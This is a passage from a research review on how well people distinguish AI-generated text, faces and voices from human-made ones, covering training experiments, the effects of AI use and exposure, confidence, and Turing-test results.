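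AI use was associated with poorer calibration. Högemann and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a person's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% confidence would give a score of 0.25. People who never used AI tools scored 0.207, occasional users 0.262 and regular users 0.272. Participants rated their confidence from "not confident at all" to "very confident", so they may not have meant their ratings as exact probabilities. Still, the pattern agrees with Xue and colleagues' finding that frequent users tended to be more overconfident.

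Unlike these three studies, *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured the use of AI specifically for writing. It analysed the answers of 390 Japanese adults who had read eight comments on a government proposal, seven by different AI models and one by a person. Participants reported how often they used AI for writing in daily life, from never to almost every day, and described how they had reached their verdicts. The researchers sorted them into four groups by these descriptions and estimated the effect of AI use within each. In three groups the estimate slightly favoured frequent users, but in all four the margin of error included zero.

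This is the closest large-scale test of Russell and colleagues' idea, but it is a poor test of skill because someone who called everything AI would have got seven out of eight right. Participants identified the AI texts correctly 44% of the time, but this does not mean they did worse than chance, because Zaitsu and colleagues counted "neither" as a wrong answer. The survey also dates from January 2025, so it does not show how well people do after nearly two more years of practice.

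### Teachers, translators and older people

People who read for a living have mostly been no better than the public at telling AI writing from human writing. Ramos includes a study in which eight experienced reviewers of surgical research struggled to tell real abstracts from AI-written ones, and another in which seven university instructors scored close to chance at telling students' questions from a machine's. Both groups are too small to show much on their own. Zaitsu and colleagues describe a larger experiment by Fleckenstein and colleagues in which neither 89 novices nor 200 teachers could distinguish ChatGPT's essays from students', though teachers with longer experience may have been somewhat more accurate.

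They also describe an essay contest that Silva and colleagues ran at the medical journal *Stroke*. Members of the editorial board had difficulty telling human essays from AI ones, but those who had used language models before were more accurate, which gives some support to the idea that people learn to recognise AI writing by using AI.

Translators attend to every word of a text, so they are a good test of whether close reading is enough to recognise AI writing. Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, gave professional translators in Milan three short stories in Italian, two by GPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia. They rated how likely each was to be AI-written, knowing that anything from none to all three might be. Of the 68 who gave complete ratings, 11 clearly identified Moravia's story as the human one. Another nine distinguished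 it from the other two just as clearly, but rated it as the AI-written one.

By Farrell's calculation, a translator guessing at random had a one-in-twelve chance of getting the right pattern, so about six of the 68 should have got it by luck. The chance that 11 or more would do so was about 2.5%, or 13% if the translators assumed that at least one story was human, as most of them probably did. Some may well have recognised AI writing, but a nearly equal number gave reversed answers, which suggests that many sensed a difference without knowing what it meant. Those who judged correctly tended to mention plot contradictions and sentences of monotonous length. Correct grammar and emotional tone often misled people. Years of experience as a translator made no difference.

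Working with visual media did not help much either. In Högemann and colleagues' study, the 15 people who did so, professionally or privately, averaged 32.2 correct answers, against 31.8 for everyone else.

If older people use AI less and also judge less accurately for some other reason, an effect of age could be mistaken for an effect of AI use. Högemann and colleagues found that accuracy on images fell with age, from about 33 correct answers among people aged 25 to 34 to 29 among those aged 55 to 64, although the older group had only ten people. Age seems to matter little for text and conversation. Farrell, Zaitsu and colleagues, and Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect. Neither did Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) in *TURING*, where 214 participants judged texts in ten genres and were right about 59% of the time.

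### Learning, selection or the kind of use

Russell and colleagues' experts may have learned to recognise AI writing by working with it, or their skill may have led them to that work. People who quickly notice clichés and false notes are more likely to become editors, and editors who are good at finding the faults in AI drafts are more likely to be paid to fix them. This self-selection could produce the experts' results even if using AI taught them very little.

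Several studies have linked accuracy to traits other than AI use. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (Chein, Martinez and Barone, 2024) found that fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, strongly predicted how well people told AI texts from human ones. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of news texts with 1,054 participants, found that people who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source more accurately (a correlation of 0.35). This is odd, because the participants as a whole could not tell the two sources apart. If those familiar with fake news did better than chance, the others must have done worse than chance. If people who reason well or follow the news closely also take up AI sooner, AI use will appear in a survey to explain an ability they already had.

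General skill with language cannot fully explain this. Three of the four poor judges in Russell and colleagues' first batch also worked with words: one was a writer, one a tutor and copywriter, and one did transcription and editing. The translators and academic reviewers also read closely for a living, and few of them did exceptionally well.

How the five experts used AI may matter more than how often they used it. An editor revising an AI draft knows where it came from, reads it slowly, and has to find and change whatever sounds wrong. If the editor also works on human drafts, they get something close to labelled exposure. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula has no reason to study its prose. This would explain why the daily user in finance did no better than chance, and why surveys that count only how often people use chatbots find so little link between use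 and recognition. The weak result from Zaitsu and colleagues' question about writing counts only slightly against this explanation, because "using AI for writing" covers both careful editing and sending a chatbot's email unedited.

In Chein and colleagues' study, heavier users of smartphones and social media were more likely to mistake AI texts for human ones. Temple University (2025), where the research took place, suggests that greater exposure may be making AI content seem more human. But the study measured people's phone and social media habits, not how much AI text they had encountered. Heavy phone users may have read the texts less carefully.

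Only an experiment could settle how much the editors learned from their work. Researchers would need to randomly assign people with similar reading skills to edit either AI or human drafts for a few months, and test everyone before and after on articles from a generator neither group had worked with. No published study appears to have done this, or to have repeated Russell and colleagues' comparison with a large group of editors chosen before anyone knew their scores.

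## Can people learn by practising with the answers shown?

In experiments, people who practise with the answers shown usually get better at recognising AI, often within an hour. Unlike surveys of AI users, these experiments can show whether people learned the skill or had it all along, because researchers decide who sees the answers. The gains range from a few percentage points to a doubling of accuracy, but researchers have mostly tested people on output from the same generators they practised with.

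### Czech texts with and without feedback

For *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) recruited 254 native Czech speakers, most of them young and university-educated. The researchers gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of passages from a broad collection of Czech writing and speech, and told it to continue each one in the same style. They then paired about 100 words of each AI continuation with about 100 words of the real one.

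Each participant read 17 pairs of texts, said which one a human had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Some participants, chosen at random, saw the correct labels after every pair, while the others got their results only at the end.

Participants who saw the answers were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. These scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.55 and 0.19. Because this was a forced choice, greater suspicion of AI cannot explain the difference.

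The 65.1% includes the first few pairs, when participants had hardly begun to learn. In the researchers' statistical model, someone who started at 55% would have reached roughly 75% by the last pair, but scores in individual rounds varied too much to confirm this. Participants who did not see the answers did not measurably improve as they read more AI texts.

Participants tended to assume that the easier text to read was the human one, but they found the AI text easier in about 70% of pairs. They also expected AI to sound stiff and formal, like an official document. Those who saw the answers relied much less on both assumptions, which suggests they learned to discount them even though nobody told them what to look for.

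Feedback also improved calibration. Average confidence was almost the same in the two groups, at a little over 4. Without feedback, the surer people felt, the more often they were wrong, and less than half of their answers at the highest confidence rating were right. A few people were wrong so consistently that they were probably following a rule that gave the wrong answer. With feedback, errors no longer increased with confidence, and people's most confident answers were far more accurate.

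How often participants used AI made no clear difference in either group, which agrees with most of the surveys.

Milička and colleagues did not test anyone after the feedback stopped, so their experiment shows that people learned but not how well the learning lasts. They also ran GPT-4o with a setting that makes it choose the most likely next word every time, which tends to produce repetitive prose. In one AI passage, a mushroom expert begins four sentences in a row with "I love". Text from an ordinary chatbot might have given people less to learn from.

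### Faces and overall impressions

The largest gains come from an experiment in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used faces from StyleGAN3, a generative adversarial network that Nvidia released in 2021. Some details come from *People can learn to spot AI faces*, an article for general readers by Dawel, Mah and colleagues.

At the Australian National University, 45 people rated around 100 faces for distinctiveness, memorability, proportion, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The researchers told them which faces were AI-generated, but not how AI and real faces differed on these qualities. Participants had to work out for themselves that the AI faces tended to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive.

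Before and after this training, participants saw sets of three new faces and picked the one made by AI. Guessing would give 33% accuracy. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, so d′ rose from about 0.2 to about 1.6. Every participant improved, and several came close to 100%. Their confidence matched their accuracy only after the training.

People might do better on a second test because they have taken it before. Dawel and colleagues ran a control study in which people took the test twice, and found that this practice did not explain the gain. A team at the University of Victoria in Canada then repeated the training with equally strong results, and the training worked just as well online.

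Forty-five people is a small sample, but such a large and consistent improvement is unlikely to be luck. It is less clear which part of the training produced it. Participants looked carefully at about 100 faces, saw the labels, and rated the six qualities, and any of these might have been enough. The researchers had an informal hint that the labels matter most. A team member quoted in the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* recalls that they gradually developed a feel for which faces looked like AI as they worked with the images.

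Researchers at the University of Southampton combined practice with direct instruction. Their training, DISCERN-AI, takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to the university's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026). One part covers cues that people interpret backwards, such as good proportions. Another points out useful cues that people overlook, such as a polished, high-quality image. The last tells people to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which don't help. In the university's plan for the project, people guess whether each practice face is real and then see the answer.

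*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments on this training, with 661 participants in total. Three compared trained people with others who did an unrelated task. Untrained people scored below chance on faces from StyleGAN2, Nvidia's earlier generator, because they judged AI faces to be real more often than real faces. Trained people consistently scored above chance. They identified more of the AI faces and mistook fewer real faces for AI, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

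### Training people to find flaws

Most earlier training taught people to look for mistakes, such as a misshapen ear or glasses that merge into the skin. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of training with 184 people. Everyone judged 16 faces. Then 95 of them studied guidelines and marked-up examples while the other 89 took a coffee break, and everyone judged 16 more. Accuracy rose by 3.69 percentage points in the trained group, from 67.43% to 71.12%, and by 0.21 points in the other group.

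| | First 16 faces | Last 16 faces |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, trained group | 57% | 79% |
| False-alarm rate, trained group | 22% | 37% |
| Hit rate, coffee group | 58% | 58% |
| False-alarm rate, coffee group | 21% | 22% |

Trained people caught many more AI faces but also rejected many more real ones. By these averages, their sensitivity (d′) rose only from 0.94 to 1.14, while their response bias (c) fell from about +0.30 to −0.24, so training mainly made them more willing to call a face AI. The change looked beneficial because half of the test faces were AI-generated. If fewer than about 40% were, the same change would lower accuracy. With one AI face in ten, accuracy would fall from 76% to 65%.

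Training did, however, help participants spot one kind of AI face, which the overall figures don't show. Half of the AI faces came from StyleGAN2 and half from a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator that builds a picture by gradually removing random noise. Before training, participants already caught 89% of the diffusion faces but only 25% of the StyleGAN2 faces. Training raised the StyleGAN2 figure to 63%, a much larger increase than the one in false alarms, and d′ for those faces rose from about 0.1 to 0.7. This estimate rests on just four StyleGAN2 faces before training and four after, but the coffee group saw the same faces and did not improve.

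The guidelines may have caused some of the false alarms. They suggested that mismatched halves of a face could be a sign of AI, but Dawel and colleagues found that AI faces are usually more symmetrical than real ones. Anyone who applied the guideline too readily would have judged real faces to be AI because of ordinary asymmetry.

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested five minutes of training on super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, and on ordinary participants from Prolific. Trained participants in both groups looked at six StyleGAN3 faces with obvious flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, judged ten practice faces with feedback, and then saw the flawed faces again. The trained and untrained results come from different people.

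| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| d′ on single faces, ordinary participants | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| d′ on single faces, super-recognisers | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| c on single faces, ordinary participants | +0.34 | 0.00 |
| c on single faces, super-recognisers | +0.32 | −0.02 |
| Correct choices between two faces, ordinary participants | 42% | 48% |
| Correct choices between two faces, super-recognisers | 54% | 64% |

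After training, people were better at telling AI faces from real ones and no longer favoured the answer "real". The second change accounts for some of the extra AI faces they caught, but they also got better at choosing between two faces, where favouring "real" cannot affect the score. Ordinary participants improved only from below chance to roughly chance, so five minutes of training did not leave them able to identify AI faces.

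Super-recognisers gained about as much as everyone else from having flaws pointed out. Gray and colleagues had reasoned that super-recognisers would gain less if they did better because they already noticed flaws. The result therefore suggests that their advantage comes from something else, perhaps the overall impressions that Dawel and colleagues used in their training.

Training on flaws does not have to make people reject real images. The 32 intelligence analysts whom Kamali and colleagues trained got better at telling real images from AI-generated ones, with no clear change in how readily they called an image AI-generated. Their gain in accuracy was probably smaller than the published one, though. Each analyst judged one set of images before training and another after it, and the order of the sets varied between analysts. The published estimates imply that accuracy rose from 72% to 78%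 on one set and from 68% to 73% on the other, a gain of five or six percentage points.

Kamali and colleagues report a gain of nine points, which they calculated by subtracting one group's change (1 point) from the other's (10 points). But both groups had received the training, so the subtraction cancels the training's effect and leaves a difference caused by one set being easier than the other.

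The same problem affects their conclusion that analysts improved mainly on real photographs. When the two sets are averaged, analysts improved by about eight points on AI images and three on real ones, which also fits the published changes in d′ and c much better. Even so, false alarms did not rise, perhaps because the trainer had shown the analysts real photographs with flaws. The study had no untrained group, so some of the gain could have come from practice at the test.

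### Why overall impressions may teach more than flaws

People may learn quickly from overall impressions because they already have these impressions and only need to learn what they mean. The University of Southampton describes an earlier study in which Miller and colleagues asked people which features they had used to judge faces. A computer program using those features sorted the faces with 94% accuracy, but the people who had named them could not tell the AI-generated faces from the real ones. This is a failure of readout, to use Zhao and colleagues' term from their work on text.

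People who score below chance notice a difference but interpret it backwards, as did the judges who took GPT-4.5 for the human. A few labelled examples may be enough to correct this. Milička and colleagues' participants made a similar mistake with text. They noticed that AI writing was easier to read but took this as a sign of a human author.

People can also use overall impressions on more images than specific flaws, because learning to check earrings doesn't help with a face that has none. The most detailed count of flaws, *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), examined 100 faces from each of five generators. It found no faulty teeth, pupils, ears, earrings or glasses in the GPT-5 faces, but more than half looked too perfect and idealised.

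An update can remove particular flaws from a generator's faces. A fraudster can also discard any picture with a visible mistake, as Dawel points out in the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026). The blandness of AI faces may be harder to remove. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* explains that generators build new faces from patterns shared by the faces they learned from, so the new faces tend towards the average. But a fraudster could get around this too by asking for an asymmetrical face or choosing the oddest of 50 pictures.

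Guo and colleagues obtained large gains by training people to spot flaws in AI faces, so Dawel and colleagues go too far in writing that such training has proved largely ineffective. Guo and colleagues trained 524 people with short videos and practice questions that explained each answer. Among those who studied the flaws of StyleGAN3, correct choices between a real and an AI face rose from 66.5% to 89.2%. This is a gain of about 1.1 in d′, a little less than Dawel and colleagues' result with the same generator. One of the flaws in StyleGAN3's faces was a pattern of tiny ovals and diamonds in the skin that becomes clear only under magnification.

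Guo and colleagues had no untrained group, and participants judged different images after the training, so part of the 23-point gain may come from practice or easier images. Still, a gain that large is hard to dismiss. People may learn as much from a reliable flaw as from an overall impression, at least when they are judging output from the generator that produces that flaw.

The amount of practice may also matter more than whether training focuses on flaws or impressions. Dawel and colleagues' participants spent about an hour on labelled faces, while Gray and colleagues' training took five minutes and used ten practice faces. In earlier research on AI text, described by Milička and colleagues, Clark and colleagues compared written advice with labelled examples and found a clear benefit only from the examples. In an experiment cited by Kamali and colleagues, Bray and colleagues found no significant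 improvement from written checklists of flaws without pictures or feedback.

None of these teams ran a fair comparison, which would randomly assign people to learn about either flaws or overall impressions, with the same faces, feedback and amount of time.

### Faces from other generators

Guo and colleagues' experiment also shows how much the benefit of training depends on the generator. They randomly assigned each participant to one generator and one of two kinds of training. General training covered flaws from all five generators, with a five-minute video and ten practice questions. Specific training covered only the generator in the participant's test, with a one- to three-minute video and five practice questions. The table shows accuracy on single faces before and after training.

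| Generator | General training | Specific training |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 57% → 68% | 58% → 68% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65% → 72% | 65% → 79% |
| GRAM-HD | 73% → 77% | 70% → 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88% → 81% | 89% → 97% |
| GPT-5 | 75% → 76% | 82% → 94% |

For every generator, specific training worked about as well as general training or better, even though it took less time. With GPT-5, specific training added 12 points, while general training added almost nothing. But outside an experiment, people rarely know which generator made a picture, so they cannot choose the right training in advance.

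General training made people less accurate at judging single faces when the AI faces came from Stable Diffusion 3.5. When people chose between a real face and an AI one, their accuracy stayed at about 93%. They could apparently still see the difference as well as before, but now used a worse cut-off for calling a face AI-generated. A long list of possible flaws could cause this by giving people a reason to doubt almost any real photograph.

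Before training, people were better at detecting faces from the newest generators in this experiment, GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, than faces from either version of StyleGAN. Players of the Microsoft quiz also tended to do better with newer generators. But Guo and colleagues did not retouch the faces, and someone trying to deceive people would be more selective about which faces to use.

None of this research tests whether training on one generator helps people detect another's output, which is the kind of transfer that would matter most in practice. Even people who took the general training had seen examples from the generator they were tested on. Dawel and colleagues say they don't yet know whether their training works beyond StyleGAN3. The Southampton experiments used only StyleGAN2, which dates from 2020.

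The skill that Dawel and colleagues' participants learned might carry over to GPT-5's faces, whose idealised look resembles the attractiveness and regularity they were trained to recognise. Other studies suggest it might not. Zhao and colleagues' judges kept relying on length after it had stopped being useful, and one of Russell and colleagues' expert readers failed completely with a new model.

Practice with one medium also may not help with another. All these experiments used short texts or still images, and knowing that AI faces are unusually symmetrical doesn't help someone recognise a cloned voice.

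### How long the benefit lasts

The Southampton team gave some participants a surprise test 20 days after a shortened version of the training, and trained people still performed above chance. The experiments also included people who had done an unrelated task, so this is good evidence that the learning lasted at least a few weeks.

Guo and colleagues invited their 524 participants back after five months, and 342 returned. Without seeing the training again, they repeated the earlier test and judged 20 new faces from the same generator. Their accuracy had not declined significantly. This is encouraging but weaker evidence, because a third of the participants did not return and there was no untrained group. The repeated test also used the same pictures, so people may have remembered some of them.

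Both follow-ups measured how well people remembered what they had learned about a generator that had not changed. A test with newer generators could give a different result, even if people had forgotten nothing.

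## What does everyday exposure without answers do?

The strongest case that exposure erodes people's ability to recognise AI concerns unlabelled content. People scrolling through a feed aren't told which posts were made by AI, so they can go on using a false rule for spotting it for years. If they practised with the answers shown, they would soon find out that the rule was wrong.

Suppose a person scrolls past 100 AI images in a month, recognizes 30 of them, and mistakes ten real photographs for AI. Nobody tells them about the 70 they missed or the ten they got wrong, so they remember 40 successes and no failures. Pavão proposed a bias like this in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* but did not test it. The paper's quiz recorded neither players' confidence nor what they remembered.

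A lack of correction explains why people might fail to improve, but they would get worse only if exposure also changed how they judge content. They may come to rely on cues that no longer work, or mistake AI content for real content because it feels familiar. Their perception may adapt until AI faces look normal. Or they may grow more confident than their skill justifies and stop looking closely.

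### Rules that nobody corrects

In a recent Turing test in Finnish, a plausible rule badly misled people. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finns to do better than Americans had in earlier tests. AI models learn from much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written standard. Finland also has one of Europe's highest rates of AI use, so people there should know how a chatbot sounds.

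Of the 66 people who registered, 55 (83%) used language models at least once a month. Thirty-six completed the test in May 2026. Each questioned two hidden partners, one a person and the other ChatGPT 5.2, and after at least three questions said which one they thought was human. Seventeen were right, 16 were wrong and three were too unsure to count. Guessing would produce much the same result, although with so few judges the test could easily have missed a modest ability to tell them apart.

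The researchers did not link the registration answers to the test results, so they could not compare users with non-users. But only 11 of the people who registered were not regular users, so at least 25 of the 36 judges were.

Judges also gave a verdict after every question, 178 in all, and explained each one. The score in the table is the difference between the numbers of right and wrong verdicts, divided by the total number of verdicts of that kind, so guessing gives about zero.

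| What the judge relied on | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language and style | 58 | −0.35 |
| Signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes | 73 | +0.14 |
| What AI can and cannot do | 24 | +0.29 |
| Experience of the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Much of the judges' poor performance came from taking colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They did this in 23 verdicts and were right twice, wrong 15 times and unsure six times. In the 120 verdicts not based on language, right answers outnumbered wrong ones by about 16, so judges did pick up some real differences.

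Segersven and Henttonen blame outdated assumptions about what AI can do. Everyday chatbot use could easily support such assumptions. A person who asks a chatbot about a tax form probably gets an answer in standard Finnish, and a hundred more such answers would strengthen the belief that AI doesn't use slang. But the AI in the test had instructions to write casually, with incomplete sentences and everyday expressions. The belief may still hold for chatbots in normal use and fail only when someone tells the AI to pass as a person.

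Judges may also have learned the rule from other people. In earlier experiments, people posed as members of a group they did not belong to, and language was the most reliable way to catch them. A judge who applied that lesson to AI would have made mistakes even without any exposure to chatbots.

The Finnish test is good evidence that people follow misleading rules, as Zhao and colleagues' judges did when they relied on length. It is weaker evidence that exposure erodes people's ability to tell AI from humans, because nobody tested its judges before they started using chatbots.

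### Faces that look more real than real ones

In 2023, Miller and colleagues found that people judged White AI faces to be human more often than photographs of real White people. The University of Aberdeen's *AI faces look more real than actual human faces* explains that this did not happen with faces of people of colour, because the generator was trained mostly on White faces.

Those faces came from StyleGAN2, and results with newer generators vary. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that 172 young adults did better than chance at telling real faces from ones made with Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, after seeing four labelled faces of each kind. But Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, tested 110 participants on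 faces made in ChatGPT and again found that people took AI faces for real more often than real photographs (about 80% against about 62%). Their average d′ was −0.50, well below chance. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that people did not take cloned voices for real more often than human ones.

One explanation is that people take familiarity as a sign that a face is real. According to Gray and colleagues, Miller and colleagues think AI faces mislead people because they seem more average, more familiar and less memorable than real ones. But a face can feel familiar just because it resembles the average of all the faces a person has seen, so someone who had never seen an AI face could make the same mistake. This would erode people's ability to tell AI faces from real ones only if seeing more AI faces made later ones look more real.

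Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, came close to testing this. They showed 54 adults 32 unlabelled faces, half of them AI-generated, and asked how attractive each one was. Participants then saw each face next to a new one and picked the one they had seen before. Finally, they classified the original 32 as real or AI.

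Participants classified about 65% of each kind of face correctly, which gives a d′ of about 0.76. They leaned towards neither answer, whereas they should have leaned towards "real" if seeing the faces twice had made the faces feel authentic. Sulimani and colleagues suggest that the repeated viewing may instead have revealed useful cues.

However, every participant had seen the faces beforehand, so the experiment had no unexposed group for comparison. The faces may simply have been easy to classify. The real ones came from a research database and the AI ones from a commercial website, so the two sets may have differed in ways unrelated to AI. The experiment gives no sign of erosion, but it cannot show that exposure helped.

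### Knowing the person in the picture

People are very good at recognising faces they know, so we might expect them to notice when an AI gets one wrong. Kramer and colleagues tested this with 100 celebrities, most of them Hollywood actors. They gave ChatGPT a photograph of each and asked for a new picture of that person in a different pose. Participants judged whether each image was real, then rated from 1 to 7 how well they had known the person's face before the experiment.

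In one experiment, 115 people judged single images. In another, 127 people judged an image placed between two photographs labelled as real. The table compares the lowest and highest familiarity ratings, using the researchers' estimates. The d′ values follow from those estimates.

| | Least familiar | Most familiar |
|---|---|---|
| **Single image** | | |
| AI images identified | 34% | 29% |
| Real photos mistaken for AI | 41% | 21% |
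| d′ | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Beside two real photos** | | |
| AI images identified | 55% | 57% |
| Real photos mistaken for AI | 45% | 31% |
| d′ | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Knowing the person pictured did not help people catch fakes, and with single images they may have caught slightly fewer. They did accept many more of the real photographs as real, which raised their sensitivity modestly, by about 0.4 in both experiments.

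The benefit may also come from fans having seen some of the real photographs before. The researchers found those through a Google image search, whereas nobody could have already seen the AI images.

The comparison photographs helped more than familiarity did, but online pictures are rarely guaranteed to be real. In a further experiment, 120 people saw three unlabelled pictures of a celebrity and had to say which one was AI-generated, or that none was. When one was, they picked it out an estimated 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four answers.

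Kramer and colleagues think that people have seen a familiar face in so many lighting conditions, moods and hairstyles that they accept a slightly wrong likeness as one more variation. The result may not extend to video, where other research has found that familiarity does help, perhaps because people can also judge the voice and how well it matches the lip movements. It may also differ for friends and relatives, whom people know in person and not mainly from photographs.

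### Getting used to how AI looks

Perception adjusts to what a person has recently seen. *Visual adaptation and face perception* describes experiments by Webster and MacLin in which people looked at a distorted face, for example one squeezed from the sides. An ordinary face then looked too wide, and a slightly squeezed face looked most normal.

A feed full of smooth, symmetrical AI faces might have a similar effect, with AI faces beginning to look ordinary and real skin rough. How much this harmed detection would depend on how a person told the faces apart. Someone who assumes that the more normal-looking face is real would start to choose wrongly, but someone who treats smoothness as a sign of AI could still tell which of two faces was smoother.

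The closest experiment used photo filters. In *Face adaptation to artificial filter characteristics*, Buerling, Mueller and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to look at celebrity photographs that were strongly blurred, strongly sharpened or unaltered. Many beauty filters use blurring to hide pores and wrinkles. Participants then saw an original photograph next to a slightly blurred or sharpened copy and had to choose the original.

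As expected, the filtered faces shifted people's choices. The effect carried over to other photographs and other people, and it also appeared when the filtered faces were upside down. Buerling and colleagues conclude that the effect comes mainly from general visual processing. They found no strong evidence that the filters changed people's lasting memory of faces.

It is unclear how long the effect lasts. The researchers found it 0.3 seconds and five minutes after exposure, but not after three seconds. They tested each interval in a separate experiment, and the first had only 48 participants, so the inconsistency may be due to chance. Earlier studies of a different change, altered facial proportions, found adaptation effects up to a week later.

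None of this shows that people adapt to AI faces in a way that makes those faces harder to detect, because the participants saw filtered photographs of real people and never had to tell AI from human. No published study appears to have tested the idea with AI-generated faces or synthetic voices.

Long exposure to artificial faces might even sharpen perception. Sulimani and colleagues describe a study by Di Natale and colleagues in which people generally remembered computer-generated faces less well than real ones, but those who had seen a lot of digital characters remembered both equally well. This suggests that they had learned to see differences between artificial faces that other people missed. However, the study tested memory rather than the ability to tell artificial faces from real ones, and people who enjoy games or animation may differ from others in other ways.

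### Confidence that outruns skill

Dunn and colleagues tested 125 people, including 36 super-recognisers, on faces after removing any with obvious flaws. Gilbert (2026) reports in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* that ordinary participants did only slightly better than chance but were still confident. The super-recognisers did a little better.

Amy Dawel, who worked on the study, thinks that playing with tools such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E gives people false confidence, because they learn to spot those tools' images, which are less realistic than the best AI faces. Gilbert mentions no test of this explanation, and Kramer and colleagues' results count against part of it, since their participants judged most of the faces made with ChatGPT and DALL·E to be real. However, the researchers had adjusted the colour, brightness and blur of those images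 to match real photographs, so casual users may mostly see images that are easier to spot.

Confidence is sometimes a guide to accuracy. Jones and Bergen found that more confident judges were more often right when the AI was ELIZA or GPT-4o, but more often wrong when it was GPT-4.5 playing its persona. Miller and colleagues likewise found that the people most often fooled by AI faces were the most confident. Ivory and colleagues found that confidence tracked accuracy for faces but not for cloned voices.

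These results make sense if confidence reflects how strongly a cue seems to point one way. A judge who sees slang and feels sure the writer is human will be right if the AI writes formally and wrong if it has instructions to be casual. The judge feels equally sure either way and, without answers, can't tell whether the judgment was right.

It is much less certain that exposure causes overconfidence. Frequent AI users were more overconfident in the studies by Xue and colleagues and by Högemann and colleagues, but confident people may take up new tools sooner.

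### Do people get worse over repeated rounds?

If exposure without answers erodes skill, people might get worse over a long series of judgements. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, say this happened in Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests. They suggest that a judge who catches one AI may expect the next to behave the same way, and so misjudge a different model.

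Jones and Bergen's results show no such decline. The Prolific workers became more accurate as they completed more rounds, and the students showed no clear change. Judges in both groups did neither clearly better nor clearly worse the second time they met an AI with the persona. Rahimov and colleagues appear to have misread the result, so there is no decline to explain by fatigue, changing instructions or exposure.

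The improvement among Prolific workers is weak evidence. It was one of many comparisons, and chance alone would produce a result that strong about 3% of the time. Jones and Bergen say judges learned their results only after the last round, but the game instructions they reproduce suggest judges would learn them after each round. If they did, the improvement could have come from feedback.

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) let each person play only once, so repetition could not affect the results. Only one of their 37 judges mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. But they also used an older model, told it to write formally and set no time limit, and the average game lasted about 14 minutes. Because of these other differences, the result does not show that repeated rounds make people worse.

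Players could also take Pavão's quiz more than once. Each session had 20 images, drawn at random from 120 portraits that included carefully chosen AI images. The 165 players completed 233 sessions and were right 54% of the time. They averaged 53.3% in their first session, and the published figures imply about 55% in later ones. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

Pavão does not report whether players saw the correct answers, so the quiz may not be an example of exposure without answers. If players did see them, the small gain could come from remembering images, because about three of the 20 images in a second session would have been repeats. Players also chose whether to come back, and those who did may have been keener or better at the task to begin with.

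Participants in Milička and colleagues' experiment who did not see the answers showed no sign of getting worse either. These studies suggest that people's ability to tell AI from humans changes little over a short series of judgements without answers. But the participants knew they were looking for AI, and most finished within about an hour. Everyday exposure lasts for years, and people pay far less attention to whether what they see is AI.

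No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to see either unlabelled AI content or none, and then compared how well the two groups could tell AI content from human content. Researchers could run one by giving two groups similar feeds for several weeks, with AI images mixed into only one feed, and then asking both groups to sort new images into real and AI.

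## Does exposure make people more suspicious rather than more accurate?

Even if everyday exposure leaves people's skill unchanged, it could make them more suspicious. They might call more things AI, trust genuine content less, or check more before acting. There is some evidence for the first two. One online community that judges images every day has become much more inclined to answer "AI", and warnings about false content can lower belief in true content. But no experiment has shown that people grow more suspicious just from seeing more AI content, and people who know AI well may be less wary of it.

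### A year of verdicts on Reddit

Members of the Reddit community r/RealOrAI post images, videos and sound clips for others to judge. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) studied the community's activity from May 2025 to April 2026. In some posts, the poster already knows whether the item is real and privately sends the answer to a bot. After 12 hours, the bot publishes the answer and a score that sums up the comments. Elmas could compare the score with the answer for 285 posts.

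The community was right 72% of the time. It caught 95 of 119 AI items (a hit rate of 80%) and mistook 55 of 166 real items for AI (a false-alarm rate of 33%). These rates give a d′ of about 1.3, which is high partly because the score pools many people's opinions. The community leaned towards answering "AI" (c = −0.2), whereas participants in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* leaned towards "human".

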